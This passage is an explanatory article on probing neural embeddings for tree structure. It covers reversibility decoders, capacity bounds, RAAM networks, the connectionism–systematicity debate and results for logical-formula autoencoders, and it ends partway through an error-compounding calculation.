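# Testing whether learned vectors keep tree structure: decoders as probes of embeddings

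## What it means for a vector to keep a tree

To process a sentence, a logical formula or a computer program, a neural network turns it into a vector, a list of numbers whose length can stay the same however long the input is. These inputs have parts nested inside other parts, and this nesting is usually drawn as a tree. Since the late 1980s, researchers have asked whether the vector keeps the tree. Their main test is to train a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the tree from the vector.

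### Trees

The formula (p ∧ q) → ¬r means "if p and q, then not r". Its tree has the arrow at the top, because the arrow joins the formula's two largest parts. This node is the root, and Purgał, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2021), in *A Study of Continuous Vector Representations for Theorem Proving*, call its label the top symbol. The root has two children, ∧ and ¬. Below ∧ are p and q, and below ¬ is r. A node and everything below it form a subtree, so p ∧ q is the root's first subtree and ¬r is its second. The depth of a node is the number of steps from the root to it, and the depth of the tree is the depth of its deepest node, here 2. The order of children matters because swapping the two sides of an implication gives a different formula.

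A sentence can be represented by more than one kind of tree. A constituency tree groups the words into phrases. In the tree for "the dog chased the cat", the root stands for the whole sentence, and its children are the noun phrase "the dog" and the verb phrase "chased the cat". The verb phrase splits into the verb "chased" and the noun phrase "the cat", and the words are the leaves. A dependency tree has no phrase nodes. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as made solely of directed relations between pairs of words. The dependency tree for the same sentence has five nodes, one for each word. "Chased" is the root, its children are the subject "dog" and the object "cat", and each "the" is a child of its noun.

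These are rival theories more than two notations for one thing. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) describes converting between such frameworks as usually heuristic and lossy. Even dependency grammarians disagree. In "from the room", one scheme makes "from" depend on "room" and another does the reverse. Some sentences also have two trees under any scheme. In "she saw the man with the telescope", either she or the man may be holding the telescope. A fully bracketed formula, by contrast, has exactly one tree, which a parser computes without error. For a sentence, the researcher has to choose a theory first, and the score depends on that choice.

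### Encoders, decoders and probes

The encoder is the network that turns the input into a vector. That vector is the embedding, written e(T) below for a tree T. An encoder does not have to receive the tree itself. The encoders of Purgał and colleagues read each formula as a string of characters, so any tree structure in the vector had to come from the brackets and symbols in that string.

A decoder is a trained function that takes the vector and outputs the structure, or some part of it. A probe is a decoder or classifier that researchers train on finished embeddings to find out what they contain. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes training two models in separate steps. The original model f first learns a task, such as judging whether a review is positive. The researcher then runs f over a new set of inputs, collects the vectors from one of its layers, and trains a probe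 g to map those vectors to some property, such as each word's part of speech. The encoder f is frozen during this second step, meaning its weights stay fixed.

Purgał and colleagues trained encoder and decoders together, so that every decoding error also adjusted the encoder. They used the decoders only to force the encoder to keep the whole formula. Success in such a set-up shows that an encoder of this kind can produce decodable vectors when trained to do so, but it is poor evidence about what an encoder trained for another purpose keeps.

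That requires a frozen encoder. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) gives a recent example using formulas of signal temporal logic, a language for stating how signals should behave over time. Its decoder was trained on frozen formula vectors for only five passes through the data, on the reasoning that vectors that capture a formula's meaning well should be quick to invert. Kulmizev and Nivre make the same distinction in general terms, between what a model does learn from given data and what it can learn. They add that one sound positive result establishes that a model can learn something, while no number of failures establishes that it can't.

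### Rebuilding a tree from two kinds of decoder

The strictest demand on an embedding is the reversibility criterion: from the vector alone, one must be able to rebuild the original tree, its shape and all its symbols. That sounds like a job for a large and complicated decoder. Purgał and colleagues observed that two small parts are enough. One is a top-symbol decoder c, which takes a tree's vector and names its root. The other is a set of subtree decoders s₁, s₂ and so on, where sᵢ takes a tree's vector and returns the vector of its i-th subtree Tᵢ:

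c(e(T)) = the top symbol of T

sᵢ(e(T)) = e(Tᵢ)

If both equations hold for every tree, applying the decoders recursively rebuilds the whole tree from its vector. The proof is by induction on depth. A tree of depth 0 is a single node, which c recovers. Now suppose the procedure rebuilds every tree of depth less than n, and let T be a tree of depth n. The decoder c recovers the root of T, and the subtree decoders recover exactly the vectors that the encoder produces for the root's subtrees. Each subtree has depth less than n, so the procedure rebuilds it by assumption. Attaching the rebuilt subtrees to the root gives T.

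For the example formula, c returns → when applied to the first vector. Then s₁ returns the vector of p ∧ q, for which c returns ∧, and s₂ returns the vector of ¬r, for which c returns ¬. Repeating the process on these two vectors yields p, q and r.

The procedure also needs a rule for when to stop. In logic the symbol determines the number of children, because ∧ always has two, ¬ has one and a propositional letter like p has none. In a program a block may contain any number of statements, so the decoder needs an extra output. The decoder in *Autoencoders as Tools for Program Synthesis* (2021) predicts at every node whether the node has children and whether another sibling follows. *Trees in the Real Field* (2018) uses only a vector x and two matrices, L for the left subtree and R for the right, and a tree has only a root when Lx and Rx are both zero.

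The weak point is the equals sign. A trained subtree decoder returns something *near* e(Tᵢ), and the next decoder has to work from that slightly wrong vector. Suppose each extraction adds an error of at most ε, and suppose the decoders are linear maps (those of Purgał and colleagues are) that stretch differences by at most a factor a. After k levels the error can reach

ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹).

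With a = 2 and five levels, the worst case is 31ε. This shows why a decoder might be nearly perfect on shallow trees and useless a few levels further down.

How success is measured also matters. Symbol accuracy is the average share of symbols in an input that the decoder gets right, and the exact recovery rate is the share of inputs it rebuilds without error. If a decoder gets each symbol right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it rebuilds a tree of 63 nodes perfectly only about 53 percent of the time. Real errors are not independent, and their position can matter more than their number. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) had language models write out a text from a single vector. Llama-3.2-1B got 99.0 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) right when it received the correct preceding text at every step, but only 0.2 percent when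 it had to continue from its own output. The few errors were at the first two tokens, and everything after them went wrong. A wrong symbol at the root of a tree can cause later errors in the same way, particularly if it has the wrong number of children.

### How much a vector can hold

No training method can make the encoding perfectly reversible for all trees. Purgał and colleagues note that there are infinitely many formulas but only finitely many vectors of a given length when a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Some formulas must therefore share a vector, and no decoder can tell those apart.

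Trees of modest size are far below that limit. A full binary tree of depth 5, in which every node above the bottom level has two children, has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 nodes. With 100 possible symbols per node, there are 100⁶³ such trees, and identifying one takes 63 × log₂100, or about 419 bits. Allowing any node to lack one or both of its children adds less than half a bit, since trees with all 63 nodes make up nearly three quarters of the total. A vector of 128 numbers at 32 bits each holds 4,096 bits, nearly ten times what is needed.

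Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general form of this bound for text. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can single out at most

L ≤ d × b / log₂|V|

tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|. By that formula the 128-number vector has room for 616 symbols from an alphabet of 100.

The spare capacity runs out quickly as depth increases, because each extra level roughly doubles the number of nodes. A tree of depth 8 needs about 3,395 bits and still fits, but one of depth 9 needs about 6,797 and does not. *Tree Echo State Autoencoders with Grammars* (2020) likewise notes, citing earlier theory, that the dimension of the vector has to grow exponentially with tree depth to distinguish all possible trees.

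So on raw storage alone, a 128-number vector could manage full trees of depth 8. Purgał and colleagues, with vectors of that length, recovered formulas up to a depth of about 5, and they put the failure beyond that down to the practical limit on the size of the encoding. The count suggests that size in bits is probably not what gave out first. Precision is a better suspect. Spread 419 bits over 128 numbers and each number has to carry about 3.3 bits, which means that a decoder must reliably tell apart some ten different levels of it. At depth 6 it must tell apart nearly a hundred levels, and at depth 7 nearly ten thousand. A computer stores such differences easily, but a smooth decoder that works from slightly wrong inputs may not resolve them. (Real formulas are sparser and more predictable than these full trees, so the figures are only a guide.)

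*Banach-Tarski Embeddings and Transformers* (2023) reports an experiment on 196,000 embeddings of random trees with 5 to 25 nodes and 100 possible labels, in vectors of 50 to 2,000 numbers. The labels of a 25-node tree take about 166 bits, and even a vector of 50 32-bit numbers has 1,600. Yet the success rate was 100 percent for only some combinations of tree size and vector dimension.

Learnability may also limit what a vector keeps. Instead of using an encoder, Kuratov and colleagues searched for the best vector for each text separately, holding fixed the language model that read it back. They found single vectors from which a model reproduced up to 1,568 tokens at better than 99 percent accuracy, while trained encoders typically achieve lossless compression by a factor of about ten at most. Vectors that hold far more therefore exist, but the usual training does not find encoders that produce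 them. Even the direct search left most of the space unused. Llama-3.2-1B's vectors, with 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, have room for about 1,931 tokens, but on book text the vector added only about 426 correctly decoded tokens, or 22 percent of that capacity.

### Present, readable, used

"The vector keeps the tree" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is *present*: the vector narrows down which tree lay behind it, whether or not anyone has a practical way to work it out. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make this precise as mutual information,

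I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the grammatical structure T before one sees the vector R, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. If no two sentences share a vector, then the vector determines the sentence, and it holds exactly as much about the structure as the sentence did. An ambiguous sentence stays ambiguous. For a bracketed formula nothing at all remains uncertain.

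Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share a vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for standard decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. With randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, two different prompts get different vectors at the last token with probability one. The theorem applies to prompts up to a fixed length and assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. Nikolaou and colleagues name quantization, the rounding of numbers to a coarse grid, as an exception. By the bound of Kuratov and colleagues, there are more possible texts of 2,000 tokens than vectors of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers, so some of those texts must share a stored vector. Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared vectors in billions of comparisons on six language models, which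 is unsurprising because they tested only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

A modern language model's vectors almost certainly contain the information needed to recover the tree, so a very powerful probe's success shows little. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that a researcher who optimises only for the probe's performance learns about the sentence but nothing about the representation.

The second claim is that the tree is *readable*, meaning that a simple decoder can extract it. An encrypted file contains all of its text, but no linear map can extract that text. The hidden states of a language model may be similar. They determine the input, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says of the inversion problem that "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently". Processing cannot add information, but it can make information easier to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for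 Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that vectors from BERT, a widely studied language model of 2018, hold the same information as the sentence they came from but are far more useful to the models that take them as input.

Readability always depends on which family of decoders is allowed. *Conditional probing* (2021) builds this into its definitions by fixing a set of allowed functions, such as all linear ones, fitting the best member on training data and scoring it on separate data. This partly resolves a long argument over whether probes should be simple, since the right probe depends on what is being tested. Pimentel and colleagues want the best probe available, however complex, and they are right if the aim is to estimate mutual information. Testing whether the encoder has laid the tree out in an accessible form requires a restricted probe. It also requires checking that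 the probe did not simply memorise its training examples, and random-label controls are one standard tool for this. Low accuracy alone does not show that the information is absent or inaccessible, since a different probe might have succeeded.

Both of these claims concern the vector. The third is that the network *uses* the tree, so that its behaviour depends on it. No probe score, however high, can establish this because, as Belinkov stresses, the probe and the original model are trained separately and the experiment leaves out the model's own task. Testing use requires an intervention, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two. A researcher can remove from the vector the directions in which a probe found the property and see whether the network gets worse at its task. Or the researcher can copy that part of the vector from one input into the network's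 run on another and see whether the output shifts accordingly.

A clear shift after the removal is evidence that the network uses the information. The lack of a shift is harder to interpret, because the network may also store the same information somewhere the removal did not affect.

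## Small networks that pack trees into vectors and unpack them

The idea of rebuilding a tree by applying one small decoder repeatedly dates from the 1980s. In *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory*, Pollack (1988) introduced RAAM, a network that learns both to pack a tree into a vector and to unpack it. Its encoder and decoder learn together, as in the later formula autoencoders of Purgał and colleagues. RAAM also raised the possibility that a second network might work on the packed vector without unpacking it.

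### Packing and unpacking

A RAAM for binary trees has two parts, a compressor and a reconstructor. The compressor takes two vectors of length k and returns one vector of length k. The reconstructor takes one vector and returns two. Every vector has the same length, so the compressor can take its own outputs as inputs. This lets a network of fixed size handle trees of different shapes.

Pollack's companion paper, *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations*, used trees with word classes at the leaves: determiner (D), adjective (A), noun (N), verb (V) and preposition (P). Only the leaves carry symbols. "The old dog slept on the mat" becomes ((D (A N)) (V (P (D N)))). The compressor works from the bottom up. It packs A and N into a vector r₁, then D and r₁ into r₂, the vector for "the old dog". For the other half, it packs D with N, then P with the result, then V with that result.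 The sixth and final step packs the two halves into one vector for the whole sentence.

To decode a sentence vector, the reconstructor splits it in two, then splits each half, and continues until it reaches the leaves. Its two output halves correspond to the outputs of the subtree decoders s₁ and s₂ described earlier. Inner nodes have no top symbol to read, so the decoder only needs to test whether a vector is a leaf. Leaf codes consist entirely of 0s and 1s, so a simple test is to check whether every number lies within some tolerance of 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the decoder treats (0.93, 0.08, 0.11) as a leaf and splits (0.93, 0.41, 0.11) again. It may wrongly split an inaccurately reconstructed leaf into two meaningless vectors, or stop too early at a packed subtree whose numbers all happen to be close to 0 or 1.

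For training, the two parts are joined into one network with 2k inputs, k hidden units and 2k outputs, which learns to reproduce its input. The hidden units hold the packed vector. Each packing step supplies a training example, so the sentence above supplies six. Four of the six contain vectors that the network itself produced, which change whenever the weights change. Training checks only single steps of packing and unpacking, never a whole tree. For whole trees, Pollack relied on induction, arguing that if a reconstructed vector is close enough to the original, its parts can be recovered too. This argument follows the earlier proof of reversibility, but with approximate rather than exact equality.

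Pollack's first network had 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 20 outputs (20-10-20), and it learned seven trees. It gave similar vectors to phrases of the same type, although it was trained without phrase labels. For example, the third of the ten numbers seemed to separate whole sentences from other phrases. But the network could represent only 32 new trees. Ten 32-bit numbers allow 2³²⁰ different codes, so storage wasn't the limit. A larger 48-16-48 network packed trees with three branches at each node, such as (THOUGHT PAT (KNEW JOHN (LOVED MARY JOHN))). It could represent many more trees than it had trained on, though not the unlimited number that a grammar generates.

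In theory, a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM) can store an unlimited number of trees. Pollack considered one that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number by interleaving their binary digits. It combines 0.10 and 0.11 into 0.1101, and taking every other digit recovers both numbers exactly. But the number of digits doubles with every level of the tree. If each leaf is one bit, a full binary tree of depth 5 fills a 32-bit number. Pollack suspected that networks with infinite capacity would need activation functions based on fractals or chaos instead of the usual smooth ones.

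### A network with two hidden units

Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, trained a small sequential RAAM on all eight three-letter sequences of A and B. A sequential RAAM stores a list as a tree that always branches to the same side. The encoder adds symbols to a stack one at a time, and the decoder removes them in reverse order. A was coded as 0 and B as 1. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, held the stack, and the point (0.25, 0.25) represented an empty one. To store ABB, the encoder combines A with the empty stack, then combines the first B with the result, and then the second B with that new result.

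The decoder reads the top of the stack, which is the last letter, from one output unit:

o = sigmoid(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b).

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and gives 0.5 at zero. An output below 0.5 means A and one above 0.5 means B. The boundary between them is where the sum in brackets is zero, and with the trained weights that is the line

h₂ = 1.78h₁ − 0.801.

Points above the line decode to A and points below it to B. At h₁ = 0.6, the line's height is 1.068 − 0.801 = 0.267, so the invented point (0.6, 0.30) is above it and decodes to A. At h₁ = 0.8, the line's height is 0.623, so the point (0.8, 0.30) is well below it and decodes to B. The first point is close enough to the line that moving h₁ from 0.60 to 0.62 would change its letter to B.

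The decoder's other two outputs are the coordinates of the remaining stack, which it unpacks in the same way. The packed vector also shows the middle letter directly, since h₂ is above 0.30 when that letter is B and below 0.30 when it is A. By this cut and the one for the last letter, (0.8, 0.35) would belong to a sequence ending in BB and (0.8, 0.25) to one ending in AB. A linear probe could read both letters without unpacking the vector.

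The network recovered six of the eight sequences. It decoded BBB as ABB and BAB as AAB, both times getting the first letter wrong, which the decoder reaches last. During encoding, all four sequences that start with B pass through exactly the same point, the code for B on an empty stack. The decoder has to recover that point from its own approximations. After two rounds of unpacking, its estimate was on the correct side of the line for BAA and BBA, but on the A side for BBB and BAB. Blank and colleagues attributed the failures to the tiny hidden layer. In a layer that small, even the choice of code for the empty stack mattered. The network learned only four sequences when that code was (0, 0), whereas with three hidden units the choice made no such difference.

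### Sentences, and what other networks could read from them

The same group then packed sentences such as "rhino eat meat" into vectors of 30 numbers. Their grammar had 26 words and allowed 341 sentences of two or three words. After training on each of 100 sentences about 21,000 times, the network recovered all of them exactly, and 80 of 100 new ones. In 15 of the 20 failures, it activated the right words, but at least one of them too weakly to count. In the other five, it produced a wrong word, usually one of the same grammatical class. Twice it returned "jane" for "jeep", which had occurred once in the training sentences.

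On 20 sentences that broke the grammar, the network's exact recovery rate fell to 35 percent. Six of the seven sentences it recovered broke the rules only subtly, such as "tarzan chase bigfoot" (Tarzan isn't on the grammar's list of chasers). It did much worse on sentences like "eat tree eat". The network had learned to pack the sentences of its own grammar rather than any string of three words, and a test using only grammatical sentences would not have shown this.

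Blank and colleagues also trained separate networks on the finished vectors. Today these would be called probes on a frozen encoder. One produced all the words of a sentence at once instead of removing them from the stack one at a time. After training on 50 sentences, it filled 81 percent of the word slots correctly in another 50, so the words were accessible to a decoder that had not been trained with the encoder.

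Another network detected whether a sentence mentioned an aggressive animal. It was right on 88 percent of 50 sentences outside its training set, and on 85 percent of 100 that were also new to the RAAM. Those figures are hard to judge, because the four aggressive nouns occur 84 times in the 100 training sentences, and a network that always answered yes might have scored well too. Comparing errors is more informative. Of 15 sentences that the RAAM's own decoder got wrong, detectors also made errors on only two, so a failed reconstruction didn't mean that the information was missing from the vector.

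The most informative failure came from a detector for sentences with the same subject and object, such as "bigfoot see bigfoot". It made no errors on verbs it had not met in such sentences. But neither Tarzan nor Jane had appeared twice in any training sentence, and the detector rejected every sentence of the form "tarzan see tarzan" or "jane see jane". The vector held both words, but Blank and colleagues concluded that the network could not easily relate a word's code in first position to the code of the same word in third position.

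### Working on the vector without unpacking it

These toy languages bore on a challenge that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made in 1988 to connectionism, the view that neural networks are good models of the mind. Thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Systems of symbols explain this easily, because the two thoughts contain the same symbols in a different arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't support such structure except by implementing a symbol system, in which case the symbol system would explain why thought is systematic and the network would just be its hardware.

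Unpacking a vector doesn't answer this. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, agreed that a network which must always extract the parts first is essentially a symbol processor. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already gone further in 1990, when they criticized tensor products (Paul Smolensky's method of building a vector from symbols multiplied by positions). They held that structure-sensitive processing needs explicit tokens, so whatever stands for John must literally be a piece of whatever stands for "John loves the girl".

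The test is whether a network can operate on the packed vector as a whole. Pollack tried a small case with the 48-16-48 RAAM. Four names give 16 propositions of the form (LOVED X Y). A second network with 16 inputs, 8 hidden units and 16 outputs learned to turn the vector for (LOVED X Y) into the vector for (LOVED Y X). It trained on 12 of the 16 cases and got the other four right. The result is suggestive, but four test cases are very few, and the swap leaves four of the 16 propositions, such as (LOVED JOHN JOHN), unchanged.

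Chalmers ran a larger version in 1990. Five names and five verbs give 125 active sentences like "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones like "Michael is loved by John". A 39-13-39 RAAM learned to pack all 250 into vectors of 13 numbers. A separate 13-13-13 network then learned from 75 pairs to map the vector of an active sentence to the vector of its passive. When Chalmers gave it the vectors of the other 50 active sentences, the RAAM decoded all 50 outputs into the correct passives. The reverse transformation worked equally well. The network must have relied on something systematic in the vectors, because memorising the 75 training pairs would not have let it transform new sentences.

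Blank and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a network to turn "X chase Y" into "Y flee X". After 16 training pairs, the network was right on four sentences that only the RAAM had seen, and on three of four that were new to both networks. The exception was "junglebeast chase chimp", which became "chimp flee cheetah".

Chalmers also objected on purely logical grounds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against networks makes no exception for networks that implement symbol systems. If the argument were sound, it would show that even a network that implements a Turing machine can't handle compositional structure, but everyone agrees that such a network can. Chalmers traced the mistake to generalizing from networks with one unit per concept to networks that spread each concept over many units. In the second kind, the pattern for a word can change with its place in the sentence,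 which makes it possible to represent who loves whom.

Fodor and McLaughlin objected that showing a network can be systematic doesn't explain why minds must be, since the same architecture could also support a network that isn't. Chalmers answered that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He argued that what matters is whether normal development reliably leads to a systematic network, and admitted that connectionists had no account of development. Neither side offered much on this point. The experiments show that systematic networks exist, but not why all human minds should be systematic.

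### Did the vectors contain the words after all?

Chalmers's case depends on the vectors having no explicit tokens, which Imre Balogh tested in 1994. *Exploiting Holistic Computation* (Hammerton, 1998) describes the work in detail. Balogh set the units of Chalmers's packed vectors to zero one at a time and noted which words came out wrong. Zeroing particular units damaged particular words, whereas it should have done a little damage to every word if every unit helped to represent them all. One group of units identified the word in each position, with some overlap, and a separate unit marked the sentence as active or passive. Balogh could even edit the vectors by hand, much as one edits symbols in a list. He concluded that Chalmers had not demonstrated holistic computation, meaning an operation on the whole structure at once.

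Hammerton disagreed, arguing that Balogh had conflated the representation with the operation. Hammerton defined a computation as holistic if it acts on all the constituents simultaneously without having to search for them. A network that transforms 13 numbers in parallel meets this definition even if each word has its own group of numbers. Hammerton accepted that, under this definition, nearly every feed-forward network performs holistic computation in a trivial sense, as does a parallel computer rearranging an array.

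This preserves the claim that the network needed no unpacking, but it does not make the experiment a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin, who had said that explicit tokens are necessary. If Balogh was right, Chalmers's vectors came close to having such tokens. Hammerton pointed out, however, that the network may have learned this layout because the task was simple, and that harder tasks or sequential RAAMs might not produce it. Lonnie Chrisman had looked for units with a fixed meaning in a sequential RAAM and found them only occasionally, within small groups of related sentences.

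Chalmers's perfect score is also limited evidence of systematicity. The 75 training sentences were a random sample of 125 and almost certainly contained each of the five names as both subject and object, so the network only had to recombine familiar words in familiar positions. The detector that failed on "tarzan see tarzan" faced something closer to the harder test of handling familiar words in new positions.

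### Why the encoders generalised poorly

In the passive experiment, only the transformation network was tested on new sentences, because the RAAM had been trained on all 250. When Chalmers instead trained the RAAM on 80 sentences and tested it on another 80, it made errors on 13 of the new ones.

Niklasson and Linaker (2000), in *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, blamed the codes for the individual words. With codes that reflected the characteristics of nouns and verbs, they reached 100 percent generalisation from only 30 percent of the sentences. Hammerton's results point the same way. With one unit marking a word's class and another marking the word, a network recovered 42 percent of its training sentences exactly. A single unit per word brought this down to 32 percent, and pairs of units chosen at random brought it down to 20. (The class-and-word code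 is the one Hammerton took over from Chalmers, so Niklasson and Linaker's gain presumably came from going beyond it.)

Those low figures come from Hammerton's attempt to repeat Chalmers's experiment with a sequential RAAM. Even with 39 hidden units, three times as many as Chalmers had used, networks trained with variants of the ordinary method recovered at most 48 percent of the 130 training sentences. A more elaborate method reached 85 percent. Depth is a likely cause of the difficulty. In Chalmers's trees a word sits at most two levels down, but in a sequential RAAM the first word of "helen is love by john" sits five levels down, and the decoder has to extract the other four words first.

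Hammerton proved that 20 hidden units are enough, so lack of room did not cause the failure. The solution in the proof divides the vector into five banks. Each new word goes into the first bank and pushes the earlier words one bank along. The decoder reads the first bank and shifts the others back. Training did not find this solution or any other, even with nearly twice as many units. Kuratov and colleagues found the same gap between what a vector can hold and what training achieves when they compressed texts. Hammerton's proof is also slightly awkward for connectionists, because a row of banks with one word in each closely resembles a list of symbols.

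Several researchers tried to make packing more reliable. Hammerton describes a version by Callan and Palmer-Brown that repeatedly applies principal component analysis, which compresses data onto the directions in which it varies most. This version trained in minutes instead of hours and generalised perfectly on Chalmers's task. *Linear Recursive Distributed Representations* describes a RAAM with linear units, designed to overcome the usual failure on new combinations of familiar parts. Niklasson and Bodén found that a tree's structure was available in the standard RAAM's vector, but information about its constituents often was not, especially when they were deeply embedded. A probe for tree shape could therefore succeed even when no decoder could rebuild the whole tree from the vector.

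Encoders that reconstructed sentences more accurately didn't always produce better vectors for other tasks. Hammerton trained active-to-passive networks on vectors from several of the imperfect encoders and counted the errors they added to those the RAAM already made. With an encoder that recovered only half of its training sentences, the transformation network eventually added no errors, even on pairs held back from its training. With the encoder that recovered 85 percent, it added 1.31 wrong symbols per held-back sentence, and 0.75 after longer training. Hammerton found this puzzling and guessed that the second encoder had achieved its accuracy by using a code that small disturbances could upset.

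One remedy is to let the later task shape the vectors. Chrisman's 1991 paper *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation* pointed out that a RAAM of Chalmers's kind learns its vectors without regard to the inferences they will be used for. Chrisman instead trained two RAAMs with a shared hidden layer, so that a sentence and its transformed version get the same vector, and used them to translate simple English sentences into Spanish. Hammerton objected that because both sentences share a vector, the vector itself never has to be transformed. The encoders and decoders carry out the whole transformation, so the experiment no longer tests whether a network can operate on the packed structure itself.

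## Logical formulas rebuilt from a vector by two trained decoders

Purgał and colleagues gave their encoders only a string of characters, whereas Pollack's RAAM starts from a ready-made tree. Programs that search for mathematical proofs can use neural networks to choose promising steps, and those networks represent formulas as vectors. Earlier networks learned these vectors for one particular task, and the original formula mostly could not be recovered from them. Purgał and colleagues wanted vectors that could be decoded, so that a program could in principle carry out a reasoning step on vectors and then decode the result into a formula.

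### From characters to 128 numbers

The formulas are in first-order logic. Besides connectives such as "and" and "not", it has the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"), predicates that state something about objects, and functions that build new objects from old ones. For example,

∀d ∀f (disjoint(d, f) ↔ ¬intersect(d, f))

means that two sets are disjoint exactly when they don't intersect. If each quantifier forms a single node together with its variable, this tree has ten nodes and a depth of 5. In the input string, an exclamation mark stands for ∀ and a tilde for ¬.

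Purgał and colleagues took their formulas from two datasets. The "logical properties" dataset comes from TPTP, a library of test problems for automatic theorem provers. The larger dataset, Mizar40, comes from the Mizar proof system's library, which covers all the major areas of mathematics.

They compared four kinds of encoder. The convolutional network combines neighbouring characters and repeatedly shortens the string by merging adjacent positions. WaveNet, a design from audio processing, combines positions whose spacing grows exponentially with each layer, so distant brackets can influence each other. The LSTM reads the string one character at a time and updates a running state. The transformer lets every character draw directly on every other, with learned weights. Each encoder produces a vector of 128 numbers.

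The top-symbol decoder c is a single-layer classifier, and each subtree decoder sᵢ is a single linear map. If decoders this simple succeed, the vector encodes the tree in a form that is easy to read out.

### Difference training and recursive training

Purgał and colleagues trained the encoder and decoders together in two different ways. Difference training turns the two equations of the reversibility proof into penalties. Up to constant factors, the loss for a tree T is

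L_diff(T) = −log p(top symbol of T | e(T)) + Σᵢ ‖sᵢ(e(T)) − e(Tᵢ)‖²

where p is the probability that the top-symbol decoder gives to the correct symbol. The first term is small when the decoder names the root confidently and correctly. The second is the squared distance between each extracted subtree vector and the vector that the encoder produces for that subtree's own text. The total runs over every formula in the data and every subtree of every formula.

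Recursive training drops the comparison of vectors and only counts symbol errors. It starts with the formula's vector at the root and applies the subtree decoders all the way down:

v(root) = e(T)

v(i-th child of n) = sᵢ(v(n))

L_rec(T) = −Σₙ log p(symbol at n | v(n))

The sum runs over all nodes n of the tree. For example, the decoder has to identify the symbol at the first child of the root's second child from s₁(s₂(e(T))). The loss allows any intermediate vectors as long as the decoder outputs the right symbols, so s₂(e(T)) need not equal e(T₂).

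Decoding p ∧ ¬q by hand shows what the difference amounts to. Suppose there are only four symbols, each with a code of two numbers: ∧ is (1, 0), ¬ is (0, 1), p is (−1, 0) and q is (0, −1). In this invented code, a formula's vector has four pairs of numbers, for the root, its first child, its second child, and the child of that second child:

e(p ∧ ¬q) = (1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1)

The top-symbol decoder uses only the first pair, (x, y). It gives ∧ a score of x, ¬ a score of y, p a score of −x and q a score of −y, and picks the highest. Here ∧ has the highest score, 1, and ∧ has two children. The decoder s₁ moves the second pair to the front and sets the rest to zero, which gives (−1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0), whose top symbol is p. The decoder s₂ moves the last two pairs to the front and sets the rest to zero, which gives (0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0). Its top symbol is ¬, which has one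 child. Applying s₁ to this vector moves (0, −1) to the front, and the top symbol is q. Both subtree decoders are linear because they only move numbers or set them to zero.

Trained decoders are less exact. Suppose the last vector starts with (0, −1.75) instead of (0, −1). The squared distance between them is 0.56, but the vector still decodes to q, with a probability of 73 percent if the scores go through a softmax. Now suppose it starts with (0.55, −0.5). The squared distance is slightly smaller, 0.55, but ∧ scores 0.55 and q only 0.50, so the decoder picks ∧ and then tries to extract two children that the formula doesn't have. A squared-distance penalty is almost the same for both errors, while the symbol loss is 0.32 for the harmless one and 1.02 for the harmful one.

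Another weakness of difference training, shared with RAAM, is that the decoders are never trained on the slightly wrong vectors they receive in use. The encoder could also lower the squared distances by making all its vectors smaller, which wouldn't help with decoding. Recursive training does train the decoders on their own output, but it is slow because following each tree down from the root is hard to parallelise. Purgał and colleagues used batches of 16 formulas for recursive training and 32 for difference training, with 100,000 training steps for both.

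### How many formulas came back

The table gives the exact recovery rate ("formulas") and the symbol accuracy ("symbols") for each encoder and training method, in percent.

| Data | Encoder | Difference: formulas | Difference: symbols | Recursive: formulas | Recursive: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical properties | Convolutional | 44.0 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 98.4 |
| Logical properties | WaveNet | 42.0 | 72.9 | 86.5 | 98.1 |
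| Logical properties | LSTM | 45.1 | 75.9 | 87.5 | 97.9 |
| Logical properties | Transformer | 47.4 | 78.1 | 91.6 | 99.0 |
| Mizar40 | Convolutional | 0.0 | 22.6 | 0.5 | 65.8 |
| Mizar40 | WaveNet | 0.0 | 19.7 | 0.6 | 65.7 |
| Mizar40 | LSTM | 0.0 | 26.7 | 6.3 | 73.8 |
| Mizar40 | Transformer | 0.0 | 29.0 | 0.6 | 69.1 |

The training method mattered far more than the encoder. On the logical-properties data, recursive training roughly doubled the exact recovery rate for all four encoders, and even the worst encoder with recursive training scored far above the best with difference training.

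Formula depth accounts for much of this. The two methods did about equally well on the shallowest formulas of the logical-properties data. The accuracy of difference training then fell to almost zero by depth 5, while recursive training recovered formulas almost perfectly up to that depth.

On Mizar40, even the best network rebuilt only one formula in sixteen, although it got 74 percent of the symbols right. These figures are compatible because errors compound. With independent errors, the chance of getting all 15 symbols of a formula right would be

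0.74¹⁵ ≈ 0.011,

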